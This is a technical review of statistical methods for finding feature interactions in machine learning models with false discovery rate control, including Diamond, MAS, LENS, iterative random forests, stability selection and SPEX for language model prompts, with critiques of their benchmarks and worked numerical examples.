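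The count leaves out false pairs made of two important features, so the method depends on the regression to remove them. The rule also doesn't add 1 to the numerator, which would protect short lists. If no features interact and the scores are perfectly calibrated, the highest-scoring pair is an original pair one time in four. The estimated FDR at that cutoff is then 0/1, so Diamond reports at least one pair, all of them false. That alone makes the FDR at least 25%, whatever the target. If all rankings are equally likely, counting the other rankings in which Diamond reports pairs raises the FDR to about two in three.

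Gao and Sun's benchmark included data with 50 features and no interactions. On this data, Diamond falsely reported interactions in 65% of runs with a neural network and 90% with boosted trees, where nearly all the false pairs joined two features with main effects (see the next section).

### Ten simulated functions

Chen and colleagues tested Diamond on ten functions that mix single-feature terms with interactions of various orders. Each dataset had 20,000 rows, half for training and half for testing, and 30 features, of which only the first ten affected the outcome. When an interaction involved three or more features, they counted every pair within it as a true interaction. They set the target FDR to 0.2 and repeated each experiment 20 times with new data.

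Diamond's average FDR stayed below the target with every type of model. Its power was highest with a standard neural network and a transformer designed for tables, and lower with a convolutional network, which suits images better than tables. Without the regression step, the FDR exceeded the target, as it had in DeepROCK's experiments without that method's own correction.

Three other methods also failed to control the FDR. Two of them applied the Benjamini–Hochberg or Benjamini–Yekutieli correction to p-values from a permutation procedure by Cui and colleagues. The Diamond paper doesn't specify which of their three procedures it used, and only one of the three had worked well. The third method used knockoffs to estimate an FDR for each single feature, then assigned each pair the higher of its two features' FDRs. That approach can't distinguish two important features that interact from two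 that don't.

All ten functions contain several real interactions, so the experiments don't test the case where the missing 1 matters most. They may also make the rule look stricter than it is. With ten important features out of 30, an important original can pair with 29 knockoffs but only 20 irrelevant originals. If chance results come only from pairs with exactly one important feature, the rule estimates 290 false pairs for every 200 that exist. This may be one reason Diamond overestimated the FDR in the simulations.

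Chen and colleagues also tried knockoffs that were meant to be invalid, made by shuffling each feature separately. The FDR stayed below the target, though power fell, and they conclude that Diamond is robust even to poorly generated knockoffs. But they describe the simulated features as drawn from a uniform distribution and mention no correlation between them. Independent features have no correlations for shuffling to destroy, so the shuffled copies meet both requirements almost exactly and are valid knockoffs. Testing robustness would require strongly correlated features, as would testing their finding that four different knockoff generators performed about equally well.

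### Diabetes and fruit flies

The first real dataset covers 442 diabetes patients with ten features each, and the outcome is disease progression after one year. Three of the six model types identified an interaction between body mass index and blood triglycerides. The transformer instead identified two others, one between blood pressure and high-density lipoproteins and one between age and sex.

Chen and colleagues support the first interaction with three studies that they say link both features to a higher risk of diabetes. Such a link would also exist if the two effects added up without interacting. One of the studies is about osteoporosis in people who already have diabetes, and another is about weight loss after stomach surgery. For blood pressure and lipoproteins, they cite an association between the two features, which is not evidence that the features interact in their effect on diabetes.

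The fruit-fly data provide a better test. They cover 7,809 stretches of DNA, and the outcome is whether each switches on genes in a pattern in the early embryo. The 36 features measure the levels of 23 transcription factors (proteins that regulate genes) and 13 chemical marks on the DNA. Chen and colleagues compared Diamond's top five interactions with a list of well-studied physical interactions between the proteins.

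| Model | Top five interactions on the known list |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 5 |
| Factorization machine | 4 |
| Standard neural network | 3 |
| Boosted trees | 3 |

The two permutation methods had none of the known interactions in their top five, which suggests that Diamond's ranking contains real biological information. It is harder to say how much better than chance three out of five is, because the 23 transcription factors form 253 pairs and Chen and colleagues don't report how many of these are on the list. Two proteins can also bind to each other without interacting statistically in their effect on the outcome.

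For pairs that were not on the list, they looked for other support. An interaction between Snail and Twist is plausible because earlier research found that Snail represses genes that Twist activates. They explained other pairs as *transitive*, meaning that both proteins interact with a third. Twist and Zeste, for example, share six such partners.

A shared partner is weak evidence. If every protein interacts with a random tenth of 200 others, two randomly chosen proteins share at least one partner 87% of the time. The explanation also conflicts with Diamond's definition of a false discovery. Under that definition, a pair is false if it adds no information about the outcome once the real interactions are known, and this can be true of a purely indirect pair. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Diamond can't separate direct from indirect interactions.

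With a target FDR of 10%, DeepROCK reported 17 fruit-fly interactions with one scoring method and 14 with another. Five of the 17 and three of the 14 appeared in neither the known list nor a database of experiments, and the paper attributes these to transitive effects. If those pairs are false, the false discovery proportions are 29% and 21%.

Chen and colleagues ran Diamond on health data from 14,407 Americans and found direct support in the literature for three of its top ten interactions. A fairer check would be to give a reviewer the reported pairs mixed with an equal number of rejected pairs, without saying which are which. If the reviewer found support for the rejected pairs just as often, the literature search would give no evidence about whether the method works.

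Diamond also labels each interaction with the lowest FDR at which it would make the list. This number estimates the share of false interactions in the whole list down to that one. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *New tool interrogates machine learning models to uncover disease-leading biomarker interactions* instead describes Diamond's FDR as an estimate of the odds that an interaction is wrong. If one of the first ten pairs is false and the eleventh is false too, the FDR estimate rises from about 10% to 18%. A reader who takes 18% as the eleventh pair's chance of being wrong would be far too confident in that pair.

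### Control without a model of the features

In October 2026, Wen, Ren and Zou (2026), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*, proposed a way to get the symmetry of knockoffs without knowing the distribution of the features. Their method, MAS, trains a model on part of the data and splits the remaining rows at random into two halves. In one half, it replaces feature $j$ with a constant. The statistic is

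$$\hat\psi_j=(\text{error with feature } j \text{ replaced})-(\text{error on the other half, unchanged}).$$

An accurate model's predictions don't depend on an irrelevant feature, so replacing that feature doesn't increase the error. The two halves then have the same expected error, and $\hat\psi_j$ is about equally likely to be positive or negative. As with knockoffs, the number of large negative values estimates the number of false positives. MAS repeats this over several parts of the data and averages the results. It also draws a new split for each feature, because a single split would make the statistics of all the irrelevant features correlated.

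Wen and colleagues saw the effect of such dependence when they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to p-values obtained by retraining the model without each feature. The average FDR was below the 20% target, but individual runs tended to select either no features or nearly all of them.

Unlike Diamond, MAS is proven to control the FDR in large samples if the learner is accurate enough and the number of strongly relevant features grows with the dataset. The proof therefore doesn't cover data in which no feature is relevant.

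One simulation had 600 rows and 100 features, 20 of them relevant, with a target FDR of 20%. When the features had heavy-tailed distributions and a correlation of 0.6 within groups, knockoffs had an FDR of 29.5%, compared with 20.4% for MAS with a combination of three learners. Both found about 77% of the relevant features. The knockoffs matched only the means and covariances of the features, so the result shows how using the wrong distribution can raise the FDR. With normally distributed features, the same knockoff method's FDR was well below the target.

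MAS selects single features, not interactions. The outcome in this simulation includes a product of two features that applies only when a third is negative. MAS can identify all three as relevant, but it cannot show that they interact. Its FDR control also does not extend to pairs of the selected features, for the same reason that the single-feature method failed in Diamond's simulations.

Extending MAS to pairs by replacing both features at once can suggest an interaction where there is none. Suppose the outcome is $x_1+x_2$ plus noise, the features are independent standard normals, and each replaced feature is set to 1.645, the constant Wen and colleagues recommend. Replacing either feature alone raises the mean squared error by 3.7, but replacing both raises it by 12.8, which is 5.4 more than the sum of the separate increases. This difference looks like a strong interaction, although the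 two effects are additive. Using shuffled values instead of the constant would fix this for independent features but not for correlated ones.

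## Testing whether a second model learns the same interaction

Knockoffs require a model of the features' joint distribution, and refit tests can require thousands of refits. LENS, which Gao and Sun published in November 2026, requires neither. The analyst trains two models with the same algorithm on separate data, then tests whether the second model reproduces the interactions of the first. The method uses only the models' predictions, so it works with any type of model.

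### From three parts of the data to one list

The analyst splits the rows into three equal parts. One part trains the *discovery model*, another trains the *confirmation model*, and the third is held out for the test.

For each pair of features, the software builds a table of joint effects. It chooses up to 12 values of each feature, sets the pair to every combination of those values in each data row, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the predictions over the data rows. It then removes the main effects by subtracting from each cell its row and column means and adding back the overall mean. The result is the *residual table*.

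In an example from Gao and Sun, one feature has three values and the other has two:

| | Prediction, $x_2=0$ | Prediction, $x_2=1$ | Residual, $x_2=0$ | Residual, $x_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1=1$ | 100 | 120 | +6.7 | −6.7 |
| $x_1=2$ | 90 | 110 | +6.7 | −6.7 |
| $x_1=3$ | 70 | 130 | −13.3 | +13.3 |

Raising $x_2$ adds 20 in the first two rows and 60 in the third. If the 130 were 90, the effects would be additive and every residual would be zero. A pair's strength is the root mean square of its residuals, which is 9.4 here. LENS ranks pairs by strength in the discovery model.

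The *replication ratio* measures how much of the discovery model's pattern the confirmation model reproduces. If $r_D$ and $r_C$ are the two residual tables, and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the average of their cell-by-cell products, the ratio is

$$\theta=\frac{\langle r_D,r_C\rangle}{\langle r_D,r_D\rangle}.$$

If the confirmation model predicts 110 instead of 130 in the last cell and agrees with the first model everywhere else, its departure from additivity is half as large, so the ratio is 0.5. If it instead predicts 90 in the last cell and 160 instead of 120 in the top right cell, the interaction is as strong as in the first model, but the ratio is −0.5 because the pattern is different.

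LENS keeps a pair only if the reproduced strength, $\theta a$, is significantly above a threshold:

$$\theta a>\max(0.25\,a,\;0.25\,s,\;0.02\,\sigma).$$

Here $a$ is the pair's strength in the discovery model, $s$ is the root-mean-square strength of all pairs, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the discovery model's predictions. The term $0.25\,a$ excludes strong pairs that barely replicate, and $0.25\,s$ excludes pairs that are weak compared with the others. The term $0.02\,\sigma$ sets a minimum strength that doesn't depend on the other pairs. The analyst fixes all three terms before training the confirmation model.

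The software computes the ratio for each row in the third part of the data, using that row's values for the other features. It then gets a p-value from a one-sided test that compares the average ratio with the threshold divided by $a$. Finally, it applies a single Benjamini–Yekutieli (BY) correction at the 5% level across all pairs. The resulting list may be empty.

These are the results for two pairs in the first split of the French motor insurance data, on the scale of the log claim rate:

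| | Vehicle age × brand | Vehicle age × region |
|---|---|---|
| Strength in the discovery model | 0.151 | 0.060 |
| Replication ratio | 78% | 3% |
| Reproduced strength | 0.118 | 0.002 |
| Threshold | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| Decision | Kept | Dropped |

The residual tables show why the decisions differ. For new cars of brand B12, the discovery model predicts 2.3 times the claim rate that the main effects imply, and the confirmation model predicts 2.0 times. For vehicle age and region, the pattern is mostly separate corrections for new cars in each region. These corrections are about the same size in both models, but they don't match, and each model learned them from only a few hundred to a few thousand new cars per region.

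The vehicle age × brand result is about 370 standard errors above its threshold, but the standard error reflects only the choice of test rows. A new pair of models can give a different result. For bonus-malus × brand, the replication ratio ranged from 8% to 100% across five splits of the data. LENS kept that feature pair in four splits and dropped it in the other, so an analyst with only one split could have reached either conclusion.

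LENS can also miss interactions that cancel in the average table. If the outcome contains the product of three independent features, each with mean zero, the table for every pair of them is additive.

### Two models share the learner's bias

Comparing separate models removes the noise that each one fits. Let $\rho_D$ and $\rho_C$ be the average residual tables over many refits. Gao and Sun show that

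$$\mathbb E\langle r_D,r_C\rangle=\langle\rho_D,\rho_C\rangle,\qquad \mathbb E\langle r_D,r_D\rangle=\langle\rho_D,\rho_D\rangle+\mathbb E\|r_D-\rho_D\|^2.$$

The last term is the fitting noise, which gives every pair some strength in a single model. It averages to zero in the product of the two models' tables because their errors are independent.

The averages $\rho_D$ and $\rho_C$ still include the learner's systematic errors. For example, the three-leaf tree in the section on targets produces the same spurious interaction in every refit. Correlated features can cause shared errors too, because some combinations of their values never occur in the data and both models may extrapolate to them in the same way.

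The replication ratio can't detect such errors, however small they are. If both models have the same residual table, the ratio is 1, and shrinking both tables a thousandfold leaves it at 1. When Gao and Sun removed the 2% floor and tested neural networks on data with 50 features and no interactions, LENS kept an average of 403 of the 1,225 pairs. The false pairs typically reproduced only 0.16% of the spread of the predictions. Comparing each pair with the others didn't help, because the pairs were all equally weak.

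Gao and Sun prove that, as the data grow, LENS with a floor selects exactly the pairs whose long-run strength in the learner's models is above that floor. LENS can therefore select a spurious pair if the models share a large error. The three-leaf tree's spurious interaction, for example, has a strength equal to 41% of the spread of the tree's predictions, far above a 2% floor. A model with many trees will usually have much smaller errors of this kind.

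LENS also has a proven bound on the false discovery rate (FDR), which counts a reported feature pair as false if the confirmation model's reproduced strength is at or below the threshold. For two trained models, the FDR over repeated draws of test rows is at most 5% in large samples, however the tests depend on one another. The bound doesn't cover new pairs of models, or interactions that both models contain but the data-generating process doesn't.

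### How H-squared reverses a ranking

LENS ranks pairs by the numerator of Friedman's $H^2$ and leaves out the denominator. If $\Delta$ is the square of a pair's interaction strength and $M$ is the corresponding quantity for its two main effects, then

$$H^2=\frac{\Delta}{M+\Delta}.$$

Suppose pair $u$ has a stronger interaction than pair $v$. Gao and Sun prove that $H^2$ ranks $v$ higher exactly when $M_u/\Delta_u>M_v/\Delta_v$. Strong main effects can therefore make $H^2$ rank a real interaction below a much weaker spurious one.

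They tested this on boosted trees fitted to twelve functions with known interactions. Ranking by strength put 88% of the true pairs in the top 15, compared with 48% for ranking by $H^2$ and 87% for TreeSHAP, which is computed directly from the trees. Among the comparisons that $H^2$ reversed, ranking the false pair above the true one, the median $M/\Delta$ was 736 for the true pair and 103 for the false one, which correspond to $H^2$ values of 0.0014 and 0.0096.

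In one run, the ten true pairs had the ten highest strengths, but only five of them ranked in the top 15 by $H^2$. The other ten in the top 15 were pairs of irrelevant features, whose squared strengths were at least 10,000 times smaller than that of the weakest true pair.

### The November 2026 benchmark

Gao and Sun compared LENS with four other methods. Diamond uses knockoffs, and iLOCO compares prediction errors with one or both features removed. The $H^2$ refit test compares each pair's score with scores from 100 refits to data without interactions. FAST ranks pairs by how much they would improve an additive model, and the version tested here then uses validation error to choose a list of up to 20 pairs.

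They used five kinds of simulated data, each with 20,000 rows and 20 random seeds:

- *Additive* has main effects but no interactions.
- *Additive with copies* also has no interactions, but two features with main effects have noisy copies, with a correlation of 0.9.
- *Sparse* has three interactions and separate main effects.
- *Pair with copies* has one interaction, and both of its features have noisy copies.
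- *Ten functions* uses the functions from Diamond's own tests.

The last design has 30 features and the others have 50. The table gives the share of runs that returned any pair for the two additive designs, where every pair is false. For the other designs, it gives the average false discovery proportion, followed by the share of true pairs found.

| Method | Additive | Additive with copies | Sparse | Pair with copies | Ten functions |
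|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS, boosted trees | 10% | 5% | 1% / 100% | 67% / 100% | 0% / 62% |
| LENS, neural network | 0% | 15% | 0% / 100% | 3% / 100% | 0% / 66% |
| Diamond, boosted trees | 90% | 90% | 18% / 93% | 35% / 55% | 7% / 31% |
| Diamond, neural network | 65% | 90% | 14% / 93% | 12% / 20% | 10% / 29% |
| $H^2$ refit test | 100% | 100% | 96% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 72% / 96% |
| iLOCO, split | 45% | 15% | 98% / 100% | 99% / 85% | 67% / 60% |
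| iLOCO, minipatch | 100% | 100% | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 30% |
| FAST | 30% | 60% | 85% / 100% | 48% / 100% | 51% / 90% |

On the sparse data, LENS with boosted trees returned exactly the three true pairs in 19 of 20 runs. The $H^2$ test returned 74 pairs on average and the split version of iLOCO returned 399. Most of their false pairs joined two irrelevant features. For such a pair, $H^2$ divides one near-zero number by another, so it varies widely between fits. The split version of iLOCO compares four separately trained models, which differ slightly even when the removed features don't matter.

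The minipatch version's score isn't zero even for an additive function, because leaving out the small models that contain a feature changes how often the other features appear in the rest. Using 100,000 small models instead of 10,000 didn't shorten this version's lists. FAST's false pairs mostly contained one feature with a main effect, because a pair term can reduce the validation error by improving the fit of that main effect.

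The $H^2$ row is not a fair test of refitting in general. Gao and Sun calculated its p-values from the normal approximation described in the section on correcting p-values. They didn't try a refit test based on interaction strength without the $H^2$ denominator, or one that compares each pair's score with the highest score in each refit. Either could have produced fewer false positives.

LENS with boosted trees failed on the pair with copies. In 19 of 20 runs it returned the true pair and two false ones that contained a copy, a false discovery proportion of 67%. The trees had used the copies to represent part of the real interaction, so the false pairs had about a seventh of its strength in both models. The false pairs did replicate, as LENS reported, but they came from the learner and are absent from the data-generating process. The neural network relied much less on the copies, so using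 a different learner for the confirmation model might remove some of these pairs, though Gao and Sun haven't tested this.

On the ten functions, LENS missed more than a third of the true pairs, mainly because those pairs were weak. Of the 104 true pairs, 40 had a strength below 2% of the function's spread. Among the other 64, LENS found 91% with boosted trees and all with the neural network, while Diamond found 45% to 47%. This 2% cutoff is also LENS's own floor, but LENS still found about twice as many pairs as Diamond across all 104.

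Gao and Sun ran this comparison of their own method. They chose its floor using simulated data from three pilot seeds, which they left out of the results. The floor was therefore not fitted to the particular datasets in the benchmark, but it may still suit these kinds of data better than others. The number of runs is also small. If LENS returns a false pair in 2 of 20 runs, a 95% interval for the true rate is about 1% to 32%.

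To find out which parts of LENS matter, Gao and Sun removed them one at a time. When they required a pair to be strong in both models but didn't compare its patterns, about half the pairs returned on the sparse data were false, and every run on the additive data returned at least one pair. Removing the significance test hardly changed the lists. With thousands of test rows, the pattern comparison and the threshold largely determine which pairs are returned, and the significance test mainly matters for pairs close to the threshold.

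### How the floor changes the list

The next table shows LENS with boosted trees at different floors. "Stronger true pairs" are the 64 pairs in the ten functions with a strength of at least 2%. The last three columns give the average number of pairs on each list for three real datasets: the motor insurance policies, 10,459 credit applications and 30,000 credit card holders.

| Floor | Additive runs with a false pair | Stronger true pairs found | Insurance | Credit applications | Credit cards |
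|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% | 13 | 23.2 | 35.2 |
| 1% | 33% | 100% | 13 | 10.4 | 17.0 |
| 2% | 6% | 91% | 12 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 3% | 0% | 82% | 9 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 0% | 64% | 5.2 | 0 | 1.0 |

By contrast, raising the significance level from 1% to 20% changed none of the simulated lists. Analysts who use LENS should therefore justify the floor more carefully than the significance level, preferably by basing the floor on the smallest effect that matters for the application.

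On the insurance data, 11 of the 36 pairs made the list in at least four of the five splits. These included all eight pairs that two earlier actuarial studies had reported. A random choice of 11 pairs would include two or three of those eight.

The replication test also selected more useful pairs than ranking by strength did. Gao and Sun added the selected pairs to an additive model and measured its error on held-out policies. The 12 pairs that LENS kept gave about 90% of the improvement from adding all 36, while the 12 strongest pairs gave 71%. Two of the pairs that LENS kept in every split ranked only about 20th by strength, but the confirmation model reproduced 80% and 99% of their patterns on average.

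LENS misses some weaker interactions because it splits the data, so each model trains on only a third of the rows. On the insurance data, its list averaged 6.6 pairs with 20,000 policies per model and 12 pairs with about 184,000.

The credit lists were unstable across splits. Gao and Sun measured the agreement between lists with the Jaccard similarity, the number of pairs that two lists share divided by the number of distinct pairs in the two lists combined. Two lists of five pairs that share two have a similarity of 0.25. The average similarity between splits was 0.05 for the credit applications and 0.21 for the credit cards. The splits reuse the same rows, so lists from new data would probably agree even less.

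Gao and Sun call a short, changing list the honest answer when interactions are weak. The lists also left the prediction error unchanged on the credit applications and reduced it only slightly on the credit cards. A reader who saw only one of these lists, with its FDR controlled at 5%, could easily expect the lists to agree much more than they do.

### Counting how often a pair is selected

Another way to look for stable interactions is to refit a model many times on resampled data and count how often it selects each pair. *Iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions* (Basu, Kumbier and colleagues, 2017) does this with forests of decision trees. The algorithm trains several forests in turn, each more likely to split on features that were important in the previous one. It then trains forests on 10 to 30 bootstrap samples and finds sets of features that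 often appear together on a path from root to leaf. An interaction's *stability score* is the share of bootstrap samples in which the algorithm finds it.

Basu and colleagues tested the method on the fruit-fly data later used for Diamond. Twenty pairs of transcription factors had a stability score above one half, and earlier research had reported 80% of these pairs as physical interactions. The method can also find interactions among many features without listing every candidate set. In one simulation, it recovered a rule involving eight features.

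A stability score of 0.9 doesn't mean an interaction has a 90% chance of being real. Two important features can often appear on the same path even if their effects are additive, and Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't distinguish additive from non-additive forms. This may partly explain its low accuracy in Gao and Sun's ranking test, where it put 44% of the true pairs in the top 15, the lowest of any method.

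Any two bootstrap samples also share about 40% of the original rows, so a chance pattern can recur in most of the refits. LENS avoids this by training its two models on separate rows.

In a later version, described in *Refining interaction search through signed iterative Random Forests*, Kumbier, Basu and colleagues (2018) record whether each feature has to be high or low and screen out interactions whose scores could arise from simpler structure in the data.

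Behr, Kumbier and colleagues (2024), in *Learning epistatic polygenic phenotypes with Boolean interactions*, use the forests only to propose candidates. In a study of genes and red hair, they searched for interactions in 26,000 people and calculated p-values from another 4,000. For each pair of genes, the null model is the sum of two trees, one for each gene, and the alternative is a single tree that uses both. The null hypothesis is clear, but it defines additivity on the probability scale, so two genes with additive effects on the log-odds could still count as interacting.

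Some theorems show that counting features on tree paths can recover the true interactions. Behr, Wang and colleagues (2022) study methods of this type under a model with Boolean interactions in *Provable Boolean interaction recovery from tree ensemble obtained via random forests*. Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2026) prove a similar result for individual predictions in *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*, assuming that the true function is a sum of threshold rules, such as "feature 1 is below 0.4 and feature 2 is below 0.7". These results describe what happens as the dataset grows, so they don't give a limit on the share of false interactions in a list computed from 1,000 rows.

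### When a frequency bounds the number of errors

*Stability selection* does turn selection frequencies into an error bound. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, apply a selection method to about 100 random halves of the data and keep the candidates selected in at least a share $\pi$ of them. If the method selects $q$ of $m$ candidates in each half on average, the expected number of false selections, $V$, satisfies

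$$\mathbb E(V)\le\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{m}.$$

Suppose an analyst selects the top 10 of 1,225 pairs in each half and keeps those selected at least 90% of the time. The bound is $100/(0.8\times1{,}225)$, or 0.10 false pairs. Selecting the top 50 raises the bound to 2.6. With only 36 candidates, selecting the top five gives a bound of 0.87, so the method is much less useful when there are few candidates. At seven seconds per fit, 100 fits take about 12 minutes, whereas some refit tests take days.

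*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) derives the same bound for a version that uses both halves of each random split. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the method selects candidate $k$ from one half. The two halves contain different rows, so the method selects the candidate from both with probability $p_k^2$. If it selects the candidate from at least a share $\pi$ of all the halves, it must select it from both halves in at least a share $2\pi-1$ of the splits. This has probability at most $p_k^2/(2\pi-1)$.

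In the example, a null pair with an average chance of selection has $p_k=10/1{,}225$, or 0.8%. Its probability of reaching the 90% cutoff is at most 0.008%, so the expected number of false selections among 1,225 pairs is at most about 0.10. Most of this theory doesn't apply to overlapping bootstrap samples, so an analyst can't put a stability score from iterative random forests into the formula.

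The bound on false selections needs two assumptions. The selection method must be no more likely to pick false candidates than random guessing would be, and the false candidates must be *exchangeable*, which roughly means that the method treats them all alike. Interaction pairs often violate the second assumption. Boosted trees are more likely to learn a spurious interaction between two features with strong main effects than between two irrelevant features. If the learner selects such a pair in nearly every half, $p_k$ is close to 1 and the calculation above does not protect against selecting it.

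Shah and Samworth remove both assumptions by instead bounding the expected number of selected candidates that have a low selection probability. With 1,000 candidates, 50 selected from each half and a 60% cutoff, their method keeps on average at most a quarter as many candidates with a below-average selection probability (under 5%) as a single half would select. A false pair that the learner selects consistently doesn't count as an error under this bound. Like the replication ratio, stability selection can therefore remove unstable patterns but not the learner's shared bias.

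Meinshausen and Bühlmann also applied their method to pairs of genes, looking for direct statistical links rather than interactions. They tested 160 genes, which form 12,720 pairs, and set the cutoff to allow at most 30 false links on average. When they shuffled each gene's values separately, so that no real links remained, the method selected few links or none. But shuffling makes the false pairs roughly exchangeable, so this test doesn't show how well the bound holds when some false pairs are easier to select than others.

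The bound limits the expected number of false selections, not their share of the list. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) points out that this number can be greater than one. A bound of 0.05 also limits the probability of any false selection to 5%, but with a bound of 2, the false selections could be a small share of a long list or all of a short one.

The original bound can also be so loose that analysts select too few candidates. Melikechi and Miller (2024), in *Integrated path stability selection*, average the selection frequencies over many settings of the selection method instead of taking the highest. This makes the bound orders of magnitude tighter, and the analyst can choose either a target number of false selections or a target FDR. *Nonparametric IPSS* (2024) extends the approach to boosted trees and random forests, with approximate FDR control,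 but selects single features rather than interactions.

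## Interactions between tokens in language models

Most of the methods described so far retrain the model or compare the same features across many rows of data, and both are hard to do with a large language model. Retraining one costs too much for an outside analyst, which rules out knockoffs, LENS and iLOCO and leaves the fixed model as the only practical target. Comparing features across rows is hard because the features are the words or tokens of a prompt, which change from one prompt to the next. For example, the third word of one film review doesn't correspond to the third word of another.

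Removing a feature is also harder. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The sequel truly elevated the original", in which the analyst replaces "truly" and "elevated" with placeholders. Ordinary training text contains few sentences like the result, so the model's output may reflect the strange wording as well as the missing words.

An interaction score for a prompt can still vary for six reasons:

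| What varies | How the analyst can handle it |
|---|---|
| The sampled masks (coalitions) | Standard error across masks, which falls with more model calls |
| The masking method, such as a placeholder or deletion | Sensitivity analysis |
| Random choices in generating text | Score a fixed answer by its log probability |
| Paraphrases and formatting | Average the score over several versions of each prompt |
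| The set of prompts | Standard error across prompts |
| The model version | Name the exact version and repeat the analysis on others |

When a model samples its answers at random, the sampling noise can be larger than the interaction between tokens. If an analyst scores each coalition by the share of correct answers in 20 runs, a share near one half has a standard error of 0.11, and a discrete derivative made of four such shares has a standard error of 0.22. Scoring each coalition by the log probability of a fixed answer avoids this noise.

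### Searching hundreds of words for a few interactions

A prompt of 1,000 tokens has about half a million pairs, too many to score one by one. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume that only a few interactions matter and search for those. They describe the value function with *Fourier coefficients*, one for each set of features $T$:

$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{A\subseteq N}(-1)^{|A\cap T|}\,v(A),\qquad v(A)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|A\cap T|}\,F(T).$$

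For a pair, four times the coefficient equals the average discrete derivative, weighting every coalition equally. In the three-feature example, the pair (1,2) has coefficient $F=(3+5)/8=1$, so the average is 4.

The search has four steps:

1. SPEX chooses masks in a pattern that adds the coefficients together in 256 bins. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient.
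2. It repeats the pattern with some words switched from kept to masked, or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched words.
3. The sequence of sign changes identifies the set. SPEX decodes it with an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communications, which tolerates some signs that smaller coefficients have corrupted.
4. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from the bins of two other groupings, which may isolate more coefficients, and repeats the decoding.

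For texts of about 1,000 to 2,000 words, this takes 43,008 model calls. The calls don't depend on one another's results, so they can run in parallel.

Kang and colleagues measured the fit on 10,000 new random masks per text using $R^2$, the share of the output's variation that the listed terms reproduce.

| Text | Features | Terms found | $R^2$, SPEX | $R^2$, best single-feature method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
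| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Passages with reasoning questions | 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Several articles with one question | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The perfect score for the shortest reviews is unsurprising, because an 11-word review has only 2,048 coalitions and this setting of SPEX requires 16,128 masks. For the longest texts, the terms leave between 29% and 45% of the variation unexplained.

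Human annotators had marked which sentences in the question-answering articles were necessary for the answer, and SPEX also recovered more of these sentences than two other interaction methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations don't show which sentences interact, so they are poorly suited to evaluating a method that outputs interactions. If SPEX listed two marked sentences as a pair, this would count as a success even if their effects were purely additive.

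A case study used a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, answered correctly in only 11.8% of 1,000 runs. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in an irrelevant last sentence about stretching, and deleting that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%. This confirms that the sentence as a whole lowered accuracy, but doesn't test any particular interaction within it.

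ProxySPEX replaces the decoding in SPEX with the boosted-tree proxy described in the section on subset sampling. Butler and colleagues had noticed that large coefficients tend to be nested. When a set of three words has a large coefficient, the pairs within it usually do too. In 20 samples from each of two tasks, dropping one feature from a set with one of the largest coefficients gave another such set more than 80% of the time on average. Trees learn this structure efficiently because each split builds on earlier ones. ProxySPEX matched the fit of SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls, and about 200 coefficients were enough.

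Some of this nesting comes from the Fourier description. A function that equals 1 when three words are all present, and 0 otherwise, has a coefficient of size 1/8 for every subset of the three, so the pairs look important even though the function has no pairwise term. The trees fit poorly when the coefficients aren't nested, as Butler and colleagues found when they simulated functions made of ten five-way coefficients with no coefficients for smaller subsets.

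They also applied ProxySPEX to 96 attention heads, which move information between tokens and stay the same from prompt to prompt. The value function was the model's accuracy on 120 history questions with only some heads active. The analyst can estimate the error from the choice of questions without further model calls, by recording which questions the model answers correctly with each set of active heads and bootstrapping the questions.

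### Why a good fit doesn't vouch for each interaction

The Fourier coefficients turn $R^2$ into a sum of separate errors. If $\hat F(T)$ is the estimated coefficient, with zero for every set that isn't on the list, then over all masks

$$1-R^2=\frac{\sum_{T}\big(\hat F(T)-F(T)\big)^2}{\sum_{T\neq\varnothing}F(T)^2}.$$

A list of coefficients can have a small total error and still contain many false entries, because each one adds very little to the total. Suppose the output has a variance of 1 across masks, and the list contains a coefficient of 0.05 whose true value is zero. This mistake lowers $R^2$ by $0.05^2=0.0025$. A list of 100 terms could include 20 such mistakes and still have an $R^2$ of 0.95.

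The $R^2$ also measures fit on heavily masked text. About 95% of random masks of a 500-word review keep between 228 and 272 words, so $R^2$ provides little information about how the words combine in the complete review. Kang and colleagues partly addressed this with a removal test, which starts from the full text and masks the few features that the method ranks as most influential. SPEX generally did better than single-feature methods on this test, but the test, like $R^2$, evaluates the selected features together.

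The held-out masks contain enough information for an interval on each coefficient. Let $A_1,\dots,A_K$ be the held-out masks and $\hat v$ the prediction from the listed terms. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat F(T)+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(-1)^{|A_k\cap T|}\big(v(A_k)-\hat v(A_k)\big),$$

and its standard error is roughly the standard deviation of the prediction errors divided by $\sqrt K$. This is the residual correction from the section on subset sampling, applied to Fourier coefficients. With an $R^2$ of 0.7, a variance of 1 and 10,000 masks, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.3/10{,}000}=0.0055$. A Bonferroni correction for 100 listed terms makes the half-width 0.019, narrow enough to expose a false coefficient of 0.05. With the 1,000 test masks per text that Butler and colleagues used, the half-width would be 0.06, which is too wide.

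Neither paper reports such intervals or a correction for the number of interactions searched. Thies and colleagues prove a variance bound for ProxySHAP that could be used to construct an interval, but that interval, like the one above, would account only for uncertainty from the choice of masks for a single prompt.

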